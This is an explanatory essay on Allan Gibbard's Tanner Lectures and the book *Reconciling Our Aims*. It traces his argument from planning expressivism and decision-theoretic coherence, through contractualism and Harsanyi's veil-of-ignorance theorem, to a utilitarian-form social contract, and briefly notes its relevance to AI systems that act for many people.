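# Gibbard's argument from planning to a social contract, and its use for AI systems that act for many people

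## Gibbard's lectures and the ideas they start from

*Thinking How to Live with Each Other* is a set of three lectures by Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher who taught at the University of Michigan. He gave them at the University of California, Berkeley, from 28 February to 2 March 2006, as part of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values. The lectures connect contractualism, which grounds morality in terms that people could accept from one another, with utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the greatest total benefit. Philosophers usually treat these moral theories as rivals. Gibbard starts from the contractualist idea and concludes that an agreement no one could reasonably reject must give everyone the same set of aims, which makes it utilitarian in form.

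An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for many people raises a related problem, because it needs some way to combine their aims. If Gibbard is right that people who want to live together on fair terms must share one set of aims, his argument might provide a principled way to combine them.

### The lectures and the book

Gibbard had teachers on both sides of the dispute. As an undergraduate at Swarthmore College, he studied with Richard Brandt, a utilitarian. At Harvard, his dissertation supervisor was John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) did more than any other book to turn philosophers against utilitarianism. In an interview with Adler and Weymark (2021), *Allan Gibbard*, he recalled being strongly impressed by Rawls's claim that people respond more strongly to reciprocity than to altruism. Gibbard also had a degree in mathematics, and at Harvard he wrote a prize-winning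 term paper for a seminar that Rawls taught with the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. In the lectures, he likewise combines economics and philosophy, relying mainly on economic theorems to address a question about right and wrong.

The first lecture, "Insight, Consistency, and Plans for Living", is about metaethics, the study of what moral questions are about and what moral words mean. The second and third, "Living Together: Economic and Moral Argument" and "Common Goals and the Ideal Social Contract", are about what people ought to do. A short appendix states the mathematical result behind the third lecture.

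The University of Utah Press printed the lectures in 2007, in volume 27 of the Tanner series, according to Gibbard's curriculum vitae (2013). Oxford University Press published a revised version, *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008), edited and introduced by Barry Stroud. The book includes comments by Michael Bratman, who has spent much of his career on the role of plans in human action; John Broome, who had written a book on the theorem Gibbard adapts; and Frances Kamm, a critic of utilitarianism. Gibbard replied to all three.

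While shortening his reply, Gibbard cut a passage saying that he was not advocating direct utilitarianism, the view that people should make each choice by asking what will produce the most benefit. Reviewers then read the book as a defence of that view. In the interview with Adler and Weymark, he called the cut a bad decision and described the common aims as a standard for choosing a society's moral code, which would then guide daily decisions. The reviewers' reading does have some basis in the third lecture, where people agree always to do whatever they expect to rank highest on a shared scale.

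### Moral judgments as plans

Gibbard starts from an argument by G. E. Moore, an English philosopher of the early twentieth century. Moore argued that two people could agree on every fact of empirical science and still disagree about a moral question, such as whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not have misunderstood a word or made an error of logic. Moore concluded that moral facts exist but lie outside nature. Gibbard agrees that people can disagree in this way, but he explains it as a disagreement about what to do and how to feel. He thinks science can explain why a social species with language would ask such questions, but scientific findings can't answer them.

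This makes Gibbard an expressivist. Expressivists explain a word like "ought" by describing the state of mind that people express when they use it. Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* defines as the view that moral statements have no substantial truth conditions and do not typically express beliefs. In A. J. Ayer's famous early version, from the 1930s, the state of mind is a feeling, so "lying is wrong" means something like "boo for lying". People also ask what they ought to feel, and Gibbard thought Ayer's version left that question out.

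He therefore replaced the feeling in Ayer's account with something like a plan. According to planning expressivism, to judge that one ought to do something is to be in a state of mind like a plan, and not to describe a fact. For example, to judge what Julius Caesar ought to have done at the Rubicon, the river he crossed to start a civil war, Gibbard imagines being in Caesar's situation and asks himself what to do there. If he decides against crossing, he thinks Caesar ought not to have crossed.

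Gibbard admits that he uses "plan" more broadly than people ordinarily do. He means any settled answer to what to do, prefer or feel in a situation, including situations one will never face. Planning what to feel sounds odd, since nobody can choose their feelings, and he answers this worry with an example. Someone takes a piece of cake that Gibbard had hoped to have, and he feels a flash of resentment. When he reflects that the other person had as much right to the cake as he did, the resentment may subside. His judgment that resentment is unwarranted affects him much as a plan not to resent would.

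Gibbard takes moral judgments in particular to be plans about feelings of this sort. To think an act is wrong, and not just silly or imprudent, is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from other people and guilt in the person who did it. Gibbard says that his metaethics leaves room for any coherent answer about which acts are wrong, utilitarian or otherwise. In the second and third lectures, he looks for an answer by treating morality as the question of how to live with each other.

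### Coherence and expected value

In the lectures, "coherent" has a technical sense from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A prospect assigns a probability to each possible outcome. To find its expected value, one multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results.

In an example that Gibbard gave to Adler and Weymark, a fair coin sets a person's yearly income at $10,000 on tails and $40,000 on heads. The expected income is ½ × $10,000 + ½ × $40,000 = $25,000, yet a sensible person might be indifferent between this lottery and a sure $20,000. Such a person is not maximizing expected income, but the indifference is consistent with maximizing expected value on another scale. Let $10,000 have value 0, $20,000 value 1 and $40,000 value 2. The lottery's expected value is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, the same as that of the sure income. On this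 scale the step from $10,000 to $20,000 counts as much as the step from $20,000 to $40,000, so the numbers measure how much each difference matters to the choice.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage showed that the example generalizes. If a person's choices meet certain conditions, the person acts as if maximizing expected value on some scale, using numerical degrees of confidence as probabilities. Gibbard calls plans coherent when they meet such conditions. The scale need not measure pleasure, money, or the person's own welfare. A parent's scale, for example, may give great weight to the lives of children.

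### Utilitarianism and contractualism

Utilitarians judge acts or social arrangements by the total benefit they bring to everyone. The theory is notorious for clashing with common moral convictions, and Gibbard illustrates the clash with a case from the philosophers Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton. Two canoes full of children capsize in rapids. A father on the bank can save either two nearby children he doesn't know or his own daughter, who is farther away, but he can't do both. Utilitarianism seems to require him to save the two, but many people feel strongly that he may save his daughter, and some that he must.

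Contractualists use a different test. Gibbard begins from the version in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. In the canoe case, the questions are whether the parents of the two nearer children could reasonably reject a principle that lets fathers put their own children first, and whether the father could reasonably reject a principle that forbids it. Everyone involved knows who they are and speaks from their own position.

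Rawls imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where none of them knows which person they will be. The veil makes the choice fair because no one can tailor the terms to their own advantage. What they would choose depends on what else they know. Rawls gave them no information about their chances of ending up in one social position or another, and concluded that they would look after the worst-off group first. The economist John Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, gave each person an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose utilitarianism. James Lenman, in his review *Reconciling Our Aims*, points out that the two men also used the device for different purposes. Rawls used it to represent a conception of justice that he thought best fitted considered moral judgments, and he never meant the derivation to have the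 force of a theorem.

Gibbard combines Scanlon's aim of living on terms that no one could reasonably reject with the veil of ignorance from Harsanyi and Rawls, which he uses to tell when a rejection is unreasonable. He acknowledges that Scanlon would repudiate this combination.

The result is utilitarian "in form" because people who accept it all try to bring about as much as possible of one thing. Gibbard does not settle what that thing includes. It could include friendship, accomplishment or liberty as well as happiness.

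### The argument step by step

Gibbard reaches his conclusion by two routes. The second lecture relies on the notion of a person's good. The third tries to do without it, because Scanlon had raised serious doubts about whether any single notion of a person's good could play such a large role in moral theory. Both routes use steps 1 to 4, though Gibbard does not number them himself.

1. Moral questions are planning questions, about what to do and how to feel about what people do. Gibbard argues for this briefly in the first lecture and at length in two earlier books, *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) and *Thinking How to Live* (2003).

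2. People with coherent plans act as if maximizing expected value on some scale. The mathematics is secure. Whether coherence really requires the conditions behind it is controversial; Gibbard defends them with one example and otherwise assumes them.

3. The thing to want most in dealing with others is to live on a basis that no one could reasonably reject on their own behalf. Gibbard assumes this. He calls it an intuition about how to live, and addresses people who share it or might come to.

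4. Such a basis exists. Gibbard calls it the ideal social contract. Everyone will keep it and knows that everyone else will, a condition called full compliance, and people agree well enough about the facts to assign the same probabilities. These are all assumptions, and he says so.

5. A person cannot reasonably reject an established arrangement that they would rationally have chosen on their own behalf without knowing which person they would turn out to be. Gibbard argues for this by imagining an answer to someone who complains: this is how we do things, and you would have agreed to it, for your own benefit, before you knew how it would affect you. He thinks the answer has moral force. He does not claim to have found the only coherent way to interpret Scanlon's test.

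6. To choose rationally on one's own behalf, one must choose what promises most for one's own good. Gibbard stipulates this and calls it uninformative as it stands, since it does not say what a person's good is.

7. The arrangement to live by is therefore the one that promises the greatest total good, at least for a fixed population. This follows from the earlier steps by Harsanyi's first theorem, provided that something can play the part of a person's good.

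8. Now drop the notion of a person's good, and suppose that the contract lets people pursue different aims. Each person then has a goal-scale, the scale of value that he or she acts to advance once the contract is in force. Gibbard argues, with a variant of Harsanyi's second theorem, that people with different goal-scales can end up with a prospect that is worse on every one of those scales than another they could have reached together.

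9. Anyone could reasonably reject a contract with that defect. Gibbard gives a reason, which is that the contract wastes the very things it tells people to pursue. By the end of the third lecture, though, he describes the step as something he has been supposing and says that it needs more examination.

10. The ideal social contract must therefore give everyone a common goal-scale. This is the main conclusion of the lectures, and it rests on steps 8 and 9 together with the assumptions in steps 2, 3 and 4.

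11. The common goal-scale adds up the weights of separate considerations. Some of them count because of how they pertain to a particular person and give that person reason to want them counted; Gibbard calls these the person's interests. Others, such as the diversity of species, might count without being anyone's interest in particular. The scale therefore combines everyone's interests, plus any impersonal goods the contract includes. Gibbard assumes the adding up. He finds it hard to see what else could justify a coherent scale, but does not know how to prove the point.

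He also leaves open what people's interests consist in, which he calls "one of the questions in ethics that I would like most to answer". The argument doesn't determine how much each person's interests should count, either. Gibbard told Adler and Weymark that he favours equal weights, but that he cannot force anyone else to agree by this argument alone.

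## How planning leads to an ideal of reasonable agreement

The ideal of living on terms that no one could reasonably reject appears only in Gibbard's second lecture. The theory of planning in his first lecture provides only part of the support for it.

### From plans to "ought"

Gibbard holds that deciding what to do can have two stages. A person first forms preferences among the options. If several tie for best, the person then just picks one, to avoid the fate of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. Judgments about what one ought to do belong to the first stage. To think that an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. To think that one ought to do it is to think that doing it is okay and that not doing it isn't. Gibbard needs this distinction between preferring and picking because a plan to take one route home can't express the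 belief that either of two routes would be fine.

Moral judgments concern feelings as well as acts. Guilt and resentment are mostly about something a person has already done, so Gibbard adds a guilt-tinged aversion to an act one is considering. The philosopher Howard Nye had urged him to include this feeling. In his reply to the essays in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a volume on his work, Gibbard went further and accepted Nye's view that questions of right and wrong, in the narrow sense, are questions of how to feel obligated to act.

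Connie Rosati (2022), in *Gibbard on Reconciling Our Aims*, a chapter of the same volume, doubts that these judgments are much like plans. In the example of the last piece of cake, the judgment that the resentment is unwarranted comes after the resentment, whereas people make plans for the future. She thinks the judgment is closer to self-regulation. She adds that the thought that calms the resentment is that the other person had an equal right to the cake, which is itself a moral judgment and doesn't look like a plan either. Gibbard can answer the point about timing, because his plans cover any situation, including past ones such as Caesar's. To answer the point about rights, he would have to treat the belief as a more general plan about when to resent people, from which the plan for this case follows. That reply is consistent, but it uses the word "plan" much more broadly than people usually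 do.

### Intuitions to rely on

Gibbard thinks that people still need moral intuition when they treat moral questions as planning questions, even though planning doesn't require them to detect moral facts. Someone deciding whether to go to the shop may count the fact that it sells cigarettes as a reason to go, and the enjoyment of smoking as a reason to buy them. They may have no further reason for weighing enjoyment in favour of an action and suffering against it. To weigh something in this way, without a further reason, is to have an intuition about why to do things.

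Gibbard distinguishes two senses of "intuition". A *de facto* intuition is a psychological state in which someone judges something confidently, without further grounds and without feeling a need for them even when challenged. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt studies intuitions of this kind, and argues that most moral judgments are quick emotional reactions that people defend with reasons afterwards. A *de jure* intuition is a de facto intuition that one ought to rely on. On Gibbard's account of "ought", to call an intuition de jure is to plan to rely on it. Psychologists can therefore find out which intuitions people have, but their findings alone can't settle which ones people ought to rely on.

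Gibbard argues that anyone who plans over time already trusts some of their de facto intuitions. At a single moment, a person can use "I'd enjoy it" as a reason without thinking about intuitions. But when a plan spans weeks or years, nobody can rethink every earlier conclusion before acting on it. To carry on with the plan, people must treat the fact that something once seemed obvious to them as at least some reason to accept it now. This trust must be defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override it, because strong intuitions often conflict.

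People can also plan when to trust their own judgment most, for example when they have full information, have taken it in vividly, and are alert and dispassionate. In Gibbard's example of the father on the riverbank, suppose someone concludes that, in ideal conditions, they would judge that the father ought to save his daughter. To call the conditions ideal is to plan to trust judgments made in them, so the person now judges that the father ought to save her. This conclusion depends on that plan as well as on the psychological claim about what the person would judge.

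Rosati objects that trusting a judgment ordinarily means relying on its being true or accurate, which seems to require a fact for it to be accurate about. An expressivist can answer with a minimal account of truth, which Peter Railton describes in *Expressivism and Objectivity* (2022), in the same volume. On that account, saying that "the death penalty is unjust" is true adds nothing to saying that the death penalty is unjust. Trusting one's judgment in ideal conditions then means being ready to make the same judgment oneself, which is close to what Gibbard says.

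The argument from time shows only that a planner must trust some intuitions, not which ones. It also applies only to the planner's own earlier intuitions. A person planning for next month has to trust the conclusions they reached last month, but they can ignore what a neighbour finds obvious.

### Coherence and the roulette case

When intuitions conflict, we have to give some of them up. Gibbard looks for guidance in decision theory, which he describes as a systematic development of intuitions about what to do and why. His test case comes from the economist Richard Zeckhauser.

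Suppose someone must play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber pistol, but can pay to remove the bullet. In a second version, the pistol holds four bullets, and the payment removes only one. Either payment lowers the chance of death by 1/6, from 1/6 to 0 in the first version and from 4/6 to 3/6 in the second. Most people say they would pay less in the four-bullet version, but orthodox decision theory implies that they should pay more.

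The argument replaces the four-bullet game with a game in two stages. The player starts with three bullets in the pistol and no chance to buy any of them out. A player who survives must play again with two bullets, and can pay to remove both. The chances of surviving both stages are:

- if the player does not pay, 3/6 × 4/6 = 1/3, which is also the chance of surviving four bullets;
- if the player pays, 3/6 × 1 = 1/2, which is also the chance of surviving three.

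The two-stage game therefore offers the same choice of risks as the four-bullet game. A player who reaches the second stage faces two bullets and can empty the pistol, which is surely worth more than emptying a pistol that holds only one. If the games are equivalent, removing one bullet out of four must also be worth more than removing the only bullet.

To see how much more, let death have value 0 and survival with all one's money have value 1. With one bullet, refusing to pay has an expected value of 5/6, so the player should pay at most the sum that lowers the value of survival from 1 to 5/6. With four bullets, refusing to pay has an expected value of 1/3, and paying gives a one-half chance of surviving with less money. The player should then pay at most the sum that lowers the value of survival to 2/3, because ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. This means giving up as much as 1/3 of the value of survival,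 twice as much as with one bullet.

A player who still wants to pay less must deny something that seems obvious. They could deny that emptying a pistol of two bullets is worth more than emptying it of one. They could deny that only the chance of surviving and how poor they will be afterwards matter, as a parent who wants to leave money to their children might. Or they could say that it matters whether they settle the price before the first stage or after surviving it. Gibbard thinks that each option loses more intuitive appeal than it saves, but he doesn't argue this at length. He tells his audience that he can't expect them to accept it on his say-so, and admits that experts dispute whether anyone can complete the argument for classical decision theory.

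Lenman points out that the roulette example helps Gibbard's larger case by showing that a widespread intuition can be discredited by examining it. Gibbard hopes that some intuitions against utilitarianism can be discredited too. The comparison gives him only limited help, because the roulette intuition conflicts with the player's other beliefs about the same choice. To discredit a father's conviction that he may save his daughter, Gibbard would need to find a similar conflict among the father's own convictions.

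Gibbard must also explain why plans should be coherent even for a situation that almost nobody will ever face. Inconsistent beliefs must include at least one falsehood, but Gibbard can't begin there, because he explains "ought" judgments as plans and doesn't want to assume at the outset that they are true or false. His first answer is that incoherent plans can't all be carried out. Someone who plans to be in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya on the same day will fail to do one or the other. This answer doesn't cover a plan for being Brutus on the Ides of March, which nobody will carry out whether it is coherent or not. Gibbard therefore turns to complete contingency plans, which specify what to do in every possible situation. If a set of plans is inconsistent, every complete plan conflicts with something in it. Since judgments get their content from what they are consistent with and what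 they rule out, a set that rules out every complete plan gives no guidance.

This works well for Berkeley and Mount Kenya, but less well for roulette. A complete plan can include paying $5,000 to remove the only bullet and $3,000 to remove one of four. These choices conflict only if the player also accepts the thoughts that make the two-stage game equivalent, and a player who gives up one of those thoughts has plans that fit together. Gibbard seems aware of this, since he calls it a tricky question whether the demands of decision theory are full-fledged matters of consistency, and uses the word "coherence" for that reason. Mark Schroeder (2022), in *Convergence in Plan*, mentions a related point, that under expressivism the meaning of "rational" doesn't tell people how to regard Savage's sure-thing principle. The principle says roughly that possibilities in which two options turn out the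 same should make no difference to the choice between them, and death in the first stage of the two-stage game is such a possibility. If expressivists are right, accepting the principle is a matter of planning, so the coherence premise already contains a substantive view about how to choose.

### Where the ideal enters

The argument so far gives no reason to prefer one morality to another. Gibbard opens his second lecture with a saying of his late colleague at Michigan, William Frankena: "Morality is made for man, not man for morality." Gibbard takes it to mean that if people should keep moral demands even at great sacrifice, the demands can't be arbitrary and must have some value for people. But he agrees with the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick that such a morality must still rest on an intuition, perhaps about how humanity matters.

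The intuition Gibbard relies on is Scanlon's ideal. He presents it as his own plan to live with others in mutual respect, if he can, "on a basis that no one could reasonably reject on his own behalf". He then restates it as an imperative to prefer living this way most of all. In the terms of the first lecture, he has this intuition and plans to rely on it, though he says his metaethics doesn't require it. The plan doesn't specify what makes a rejection reasonable, and Gibbard intends his "You'd have agreed" retort to fill part of that gap.

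The ideal is therefore a further premise, not something Gibbard derives from planning. The planning theory explains what people are doing when they accept the ideal, and allows them to accept it without proving it from something else. Decision theory then limits how they can combine it with their other plans. Gibbard does derive consequences from the ideal, with the help of still more premises.

Rosati points to the same gap in another way. She imagines feeling the flash of resentment over the cake, then calming down at the thought that she might act on it and people would think she was a jerk. That thought might calm her just as well as the thought that the other person had a right to the cake. Gibbard's biological story explains why a social species would learn to control its emotions through language, but Rosati thinks it doesn't yet explain why people would do so by judging what is fair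 rather than by protecting their reputations. If she is right, even the concern with fairness that Gibbard starts from is something he has added to his picture of human planners.

Someone could have coherent plans and care only about getting their own way. Gibbard has told this person what moral questions are and invited them to share an ideal, but he has given them no reason to share it that starts from their own aims. Still, he doesn't conclude that their plans are as good as anyone else's. Railton quotes a passage from *Thinking How to Live* in which Gibbard says that crazy plans can be formally coherent and still amount to "vastly mistaken views of what, in itself, is good". For Gibbard, calling the plans mistaken is part of planning against them. It expresses a real disagreement but doesn't prove to the person who holds the plans that they are mistaken.

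This weakness is smaller than it may sound, because most moral theories couldn't persuade a consistent egoist either. People who accept the ideal without putting it first are a greater difficulty, and many readers are probably closer to them than to the egoist. The imperative is to prefer *most* to live on terms that others couldn't reasonably reject. A father might want very much to live on such terms but want even more to save his daughter. He accepts the ideal, and his plans may be coherent, but he hasn't adopted the plan that Gibbard argues from.

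### What makes planning shared

Gibbard states the ideal as one person's plan for living with others. But his question is how to live with *each other*, and a collection of individual plans doesn't obviously answer it.

His account of judgments about other people doesn't close the gap. On that account, to judge that Mary should do something is to plan to do it in the event of being Mary. Ayars (2021), in *Deciding for Others*, proposes instead that the judgment is a decision for Mary. Someone can do either without consulting Mary. Judgments about groups raise a further difficulty. *Expressivism and Collectives* points out that, on Gibbard's account, to judge that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq is to plan what to do if one is in the circumstances facing the United States. The article presents this as a problem for expressivists in general and an especially stark one for Gibbard.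 A country acts through many people, and no single person can be in its position and do what it does.

Gibbard relies on discussion to bring people together. He says that people think about how to live partly by themselves and partly with one another. In a passage that Rosati quotes, he says that people would reach a joint view of a person's good if everyone in the discussion came to have preferences of the same form, with the same valuations playing the same role. On this account, the view is joint because the individual views match. But the views of two strangers who had never spoken could match in the same way, so planning together must involve more than matching.

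Bratman's comment in the 2008 book has the title *Normative Thinking and Planning, Individual and Shared*, and his own work offers a much fuller account of shared plans. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, asks what it takes for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston together, and gives five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention. This rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of the car.
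3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, so long as nothing else changes.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

When people in this position follow the ordinary norms for individual plans, they normally end up acting together. Those norms require plans to be consistent, include the necessary means, and stay fairly stable. If one traveller needs help with the luggage, the other has to help in order to carry out their own intention. Bratman claims that these conditions are enough for shared intention, but leaves open whether there are other ways to have one.

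Bratman's account fits parts of Gibbard's project well. The fourth condition, for example, is a small version of full compliance. But Bratman's travellers can go to Boston for quite different reasons, one to visit a sister and the other to look for work. He counts it as a strength that people can share intentions while they disagree about what matters. People could likewise share an intention to live together peacefully, with plans that fit together, while each pursued separate aims. To show that they need a common set of aims, Gibbard needs an argument that goes beyond the requirements of planning together.

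Bratman also separates shared intention from moral obligation. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist and defender of selfishness, and insist they owe each other nothing. They can still play together, since each one intends the performance and adjusts to the rest. People can also share an intention to do something immoral, such as torturing someone, and they can share an intention even if one of them coerced or deceived the other into taking part. Any obligations between them have to come from norms that need a separate defense. Gibbard's ideal of reasonable agreement is a norm of this kind, so on Bratman's account it would not follow from people planning together. Bratman's theory is also about small groups. He notes that the links between intentions become more complicated in larger groups, but he sets those complications aside.

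### Whether planners are under pressure to converge

If neither planning nor planning together leads people to the ideal, perhaps something else makes them likely to converge on it. Schroeder asks why people with different plans ever agree in their judgments. He focuses mainly on judgments about what words mean, which Gibbard also came to treat as plans, but his answer also applies to morality. He distinguishes three sources of agreement and names them after grades of fuel.

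"High-octane" convergence comes from meaning and logic. Gibbard holds, for instance, that two situations can't differ in what people ought to do unless they also differ in some natural fact, and that every rational thinker is committed to accepting this. Anyone who denies it has misunderstood a term or failed to accept what their own commitments imply. The ideal of reasonable agreement can't have this status if, as Gibbard says, his metaethics allows any coherent answer, because people who reject the ideal may still understand every word of it.

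"Low-octane" convergence has causes such as evolution or culture. Small groups of hunter-gatherers gained from helping their neighbours but not from helping distant strangers, which may explain why people have widely believed that they owe more to those nearby. Schroeder thinks this belief is almost certainly false. Evolution may also help explain why almost everyone thinks it wrong to torture people for fun, a belief that is almost certainly true. Such explanations show why a view is common without giving anyone a reason to hold it. Similarly, the benefits of reciprocity might explain why many people find Gibbard's ideal attractive, but that wouldn't support the ideal.

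Schroeder looks for something in between, which he calls "medium-octane" convergence. It occurs when some plans defeat their own purpose and anyone can recognize this, whatever their other plans. Players of tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) mostly agree about how to play because other strategies do worse at avoiding a loss. Similarly, someone who used the word "steal" to mean "give a gift" would soon find that other people misunderstood them. The pressure to converge depends on having a goal, but for people who have that goal it is rational and not merely causal.

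The most promising model for Gibbard starts from people's wish to live together, which gives them some reason to avoid terms that others will resist. But that wish alone is too weak to support his ideal, because a ruler with enough soldiers can live with others on terms they have good reason to reject. People who already want terms that no one could *reasonably* reject have a stronger reason to avoid such arrangements, which would defeat their purpose. How close this brings them to agreement depends on what "reasonably" means. For them all to reach the same arrangement, they would need a test of reasonableness that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

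## The choice behind a veil of ignorance

Gibbard looks for such a test in the agreement that people would make before they knew how it would affect them. He introduces it with a changed version of the canoe case, in which two fathers, each with two children, think ahead to an accident on the river. One father will be on the bank, and one of his children will be in the far canoe. The other father will be away, and both of his children will be in the near canoe. The man on the bank can save either his own child or the other man's two, and each father is equally likely to be that man.

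They can agree that a father should save his own child first, or that he should save as many children as he can. Each father then works out what he stands to lose:

| Rule | Children he loses if he is on the bank | Children he loses if he is away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save your own child first | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Save as many as you can | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Either rule gives the father an even chance of losing no child. If he is unlucky, he loses two children under the rule of saving one's own and one under the rule of saving as many as possible. He therefore does better to agree to save as many as possible, even if he cares only about his own children. Utilitarianism also requires the man on the bank to save as many as possible. Gibbard assumes for now that the father will keep his word.

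The agreement depends on each father having an equal chance of being on the bank. Suppose one father knows that he will be there three times out of four. On average, he would lose half a child if they agree to save their own first (¼ × 2), and three quarters of a child if they agree to save as many as possible (¾ × 1). He would therefore hold out for saving his own. Behind a veil of ignorance, he would not know his odds, so he could not use them to bargain.

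### From a complaint to a plan

Suppose the practice is in force, and a father who has followed it and lost his child complains. The "You'd have agreed" retort is that the practice is already in force and that he would have chosen it behind the veil for his own advantage.

The retort needs both parts. If the other father would have saved his own child first, the man on the bank would be making a sacrifice for an agreement that nobody else was keeping. And if the only argument for the practice were that people follow it, the same retort could be used to defend any established custom, however cruel.

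Gibbard builds the retort into a plan for living with others by combining three conditions from the outline of his argument:

1. Want above all to share terms of life that nobody could reasonably reject for their own sake.
2. Count a rejection of an established arrangement as unreasonable if the person would rationally have chosen it for their own sake behind the veil.
3. To choose rationally for one's own sake, choose what promises most for one's own good.

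Condition 3 implies that everyone behind the veil would choose the arrangement with the best prospects for someone who doesn't know which person they will be. Condition 2 implies that no one could reasonably reject this arrangement once it was in force. Gibbard concludes that anyone who accepts condition 1 will plan to live by the arrangement.

This conclusion does not quite follow from the three conditions. Condition 2 covers when a rejection is unreasonable, but not when one is reasonable. So people might have no reasonable complaint about the most promising arrangement, and none about some less promising arrangement either. Gibbard could add that anyone may reasonably reject an arrangement they would not have chosen behind the veil. That seems a natural addition, but it is a bigger claim than the retort, because it makes the veil the whole test of which complaints are reasonable rather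 than just a way to answer them.

### Harsanyi's first theorem

Gibbard uses a theorem from Harsanyi's two-page note *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) to find out which arrangement offers the best prospects behind the veil. Economists now call this theorem the impartial observer theorem. Harsanyi sketched it in only a few lines, as Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018).

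Suppose a society has n people. Let uᵢ(x) stand for the value of arrangement x to the chooser on the supposition that they will turn out to be person i. The theorem says that a coherent chooser with an equal chance of being each person will prefer whichever arrangement has the greatest total of these values. The proof has three steps:

1. The chance of being any particular person is 1/n.
2. A coherent chooser ranks prospects by expected value. The value of x behind the veil is therefore (1/n) × u₁(x) + (1/n) × u₂(x) + … + (1/n) × uₙ(x), which equals (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)].
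3. The factor 1/n is the same for every arrangement with n people, so it makes no difference to which arrangement comes out highest. The chooser prefers x to y exactly when the total for x is greater than the total for y.

If an arrangement has uncertain results, uᵢ(x) is the expected value of x for person i, and the proof is otherwise the same.

The sum in the conclusion comes from the sum in the formula for expected value. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) makes this point and also states an assumption missing from the 1953 note, which it calls the Principle of Acceptance. When the chooser imagines being Ann, who likes apples, they must rank the possibilities as Ann would, whatever their own tastes. Without this principle, the theorem would add up one chooser's opinions of other people's lives. The short proof takes the numbers as given, so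 it does not solve the harder problem of putting Ann's values and Bob's on a single scale.

The theorem supports maximizing the total only when the number of people is fixed. Suppose one society has ten people who each have a value of 5, and another has twenty who each have 3. The larger society has the greater total, 60 against 50, but a chooser who is sure to be a member of whichever society they choose would prefer the smaller one, because its average is 5 rather than 3. Gibbard therefore limits his conclusion to a fixed population, where the total and the average always rank arrangements in the same order.

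### Ida and Jay

The fathers' agreement doesn't show how much work the theorem does. Saving as many children as possible gives a father the better average, but it also gives him the better worst case, so even a very cautious father would agree to it. Gibbard's other example separates these considerations. Two people, Ida and Jay, could live under either of two social structures, and the numbers say how well off each would be:

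| | Structure A | Structure B |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 9 | 5 |
| Jay | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |
| Worst position | 1 | 3 |

With an even chance of being Ida or Jay, a coherent chooser prefers A. If A is the established structure, Gibbard says, Jay comes out badly but has no reasonable objection. Rawls's rule is to make the worst position as good as possible, which economists call maximin, and it favours B. (Rawls applied the rule to broad social groups and to goods such as income and opportunity, so the table simplifies his view.)

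Rawls also objected that this kind of reasoning extends one person's way of choosing to a whole society. A single person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. But if Jay bears the loss and Ida gets the gain, her gain does not make up for his loss, since he has only one life. Rawls thought utilitarians therefore fail to take seriously the distinction between persons.

Gibbard replies that nobody can identify a gain or a loss without a starting point. Going from B to A, Ida gains 4 (the printed lecture mistakenly gives 3) and Jay loses 2, so choosing A seems to sacrifice Jay for Ida's benefit. Going from A to B, Jay gains 2 and Ida loses 4, so choosing B seems to sacrifice Ida. They are separate people in both descriptions, so if their separateness ruled out one change, it would also rule out the other.

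One could fix the starting point by asking what people are entitled to, as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick did. Rawls's answer was that people choosing the basic structure of a society are deciding which entitlements to create. Gibbard adds that intuitions about ownership shift with small changes in the description. People who are given a coffee mug often refuse to trade it for a chocolate bar, but would have refused the reverse trade if they had been given the chocolate bar. He thinks the veil of ignorance could supply a starting point that doesn't depend on such accidents.

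The reply works well against talk of sacrifice, but the objection can be stated without that language. Jay's level under A is lower than anyone's level under B, and this comparison needs no starting point. An objector can also say that an even chance of being Ida is worth something to the chooser behind the veil, while Jay under A never gets to be Ida. Neither point proves that B is better, but they show that the separateness of persons can still count against the argument after Gibbard has dealt with gains and losses.

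### Why the chances should be equal

Let p be the chance of turning out to be Ida. Structure A is then worth 9p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 8p. Structure B is worth 5p + 3 × (1 − p), or 3 + 2p. A is better whenever p is greater than 1/3. Someone who put the chance at 1/4 would choose B, and their choice would be coherent, because the conditions of Ramsey and Savage require people to act as if they had some probabilities but don't require those probabilities to be equal.

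Rawls gave the people behind the veil no probabilities. In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Scanlon lists the three features of the situation that Rawls thought made maximin rational. The people have no objective basis for estimating their chances, some principles could leave them in positions they could hardly accept, and maximin guarantees them a minimum above which further gains matter very little to them.

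The claim that further gains matter little may be true of income, but it can't be true of the numbers in the table, which are supposed to measure how much each difference matters to the choice. The step from 5 to 9 therefore counts twice as much as the step from 1 to 3. Maximin also becomes hard to defend if Jay's level under A rises to 2.9, because it still favours B, where Ida would have 4 less and Jay only 0.1 more.

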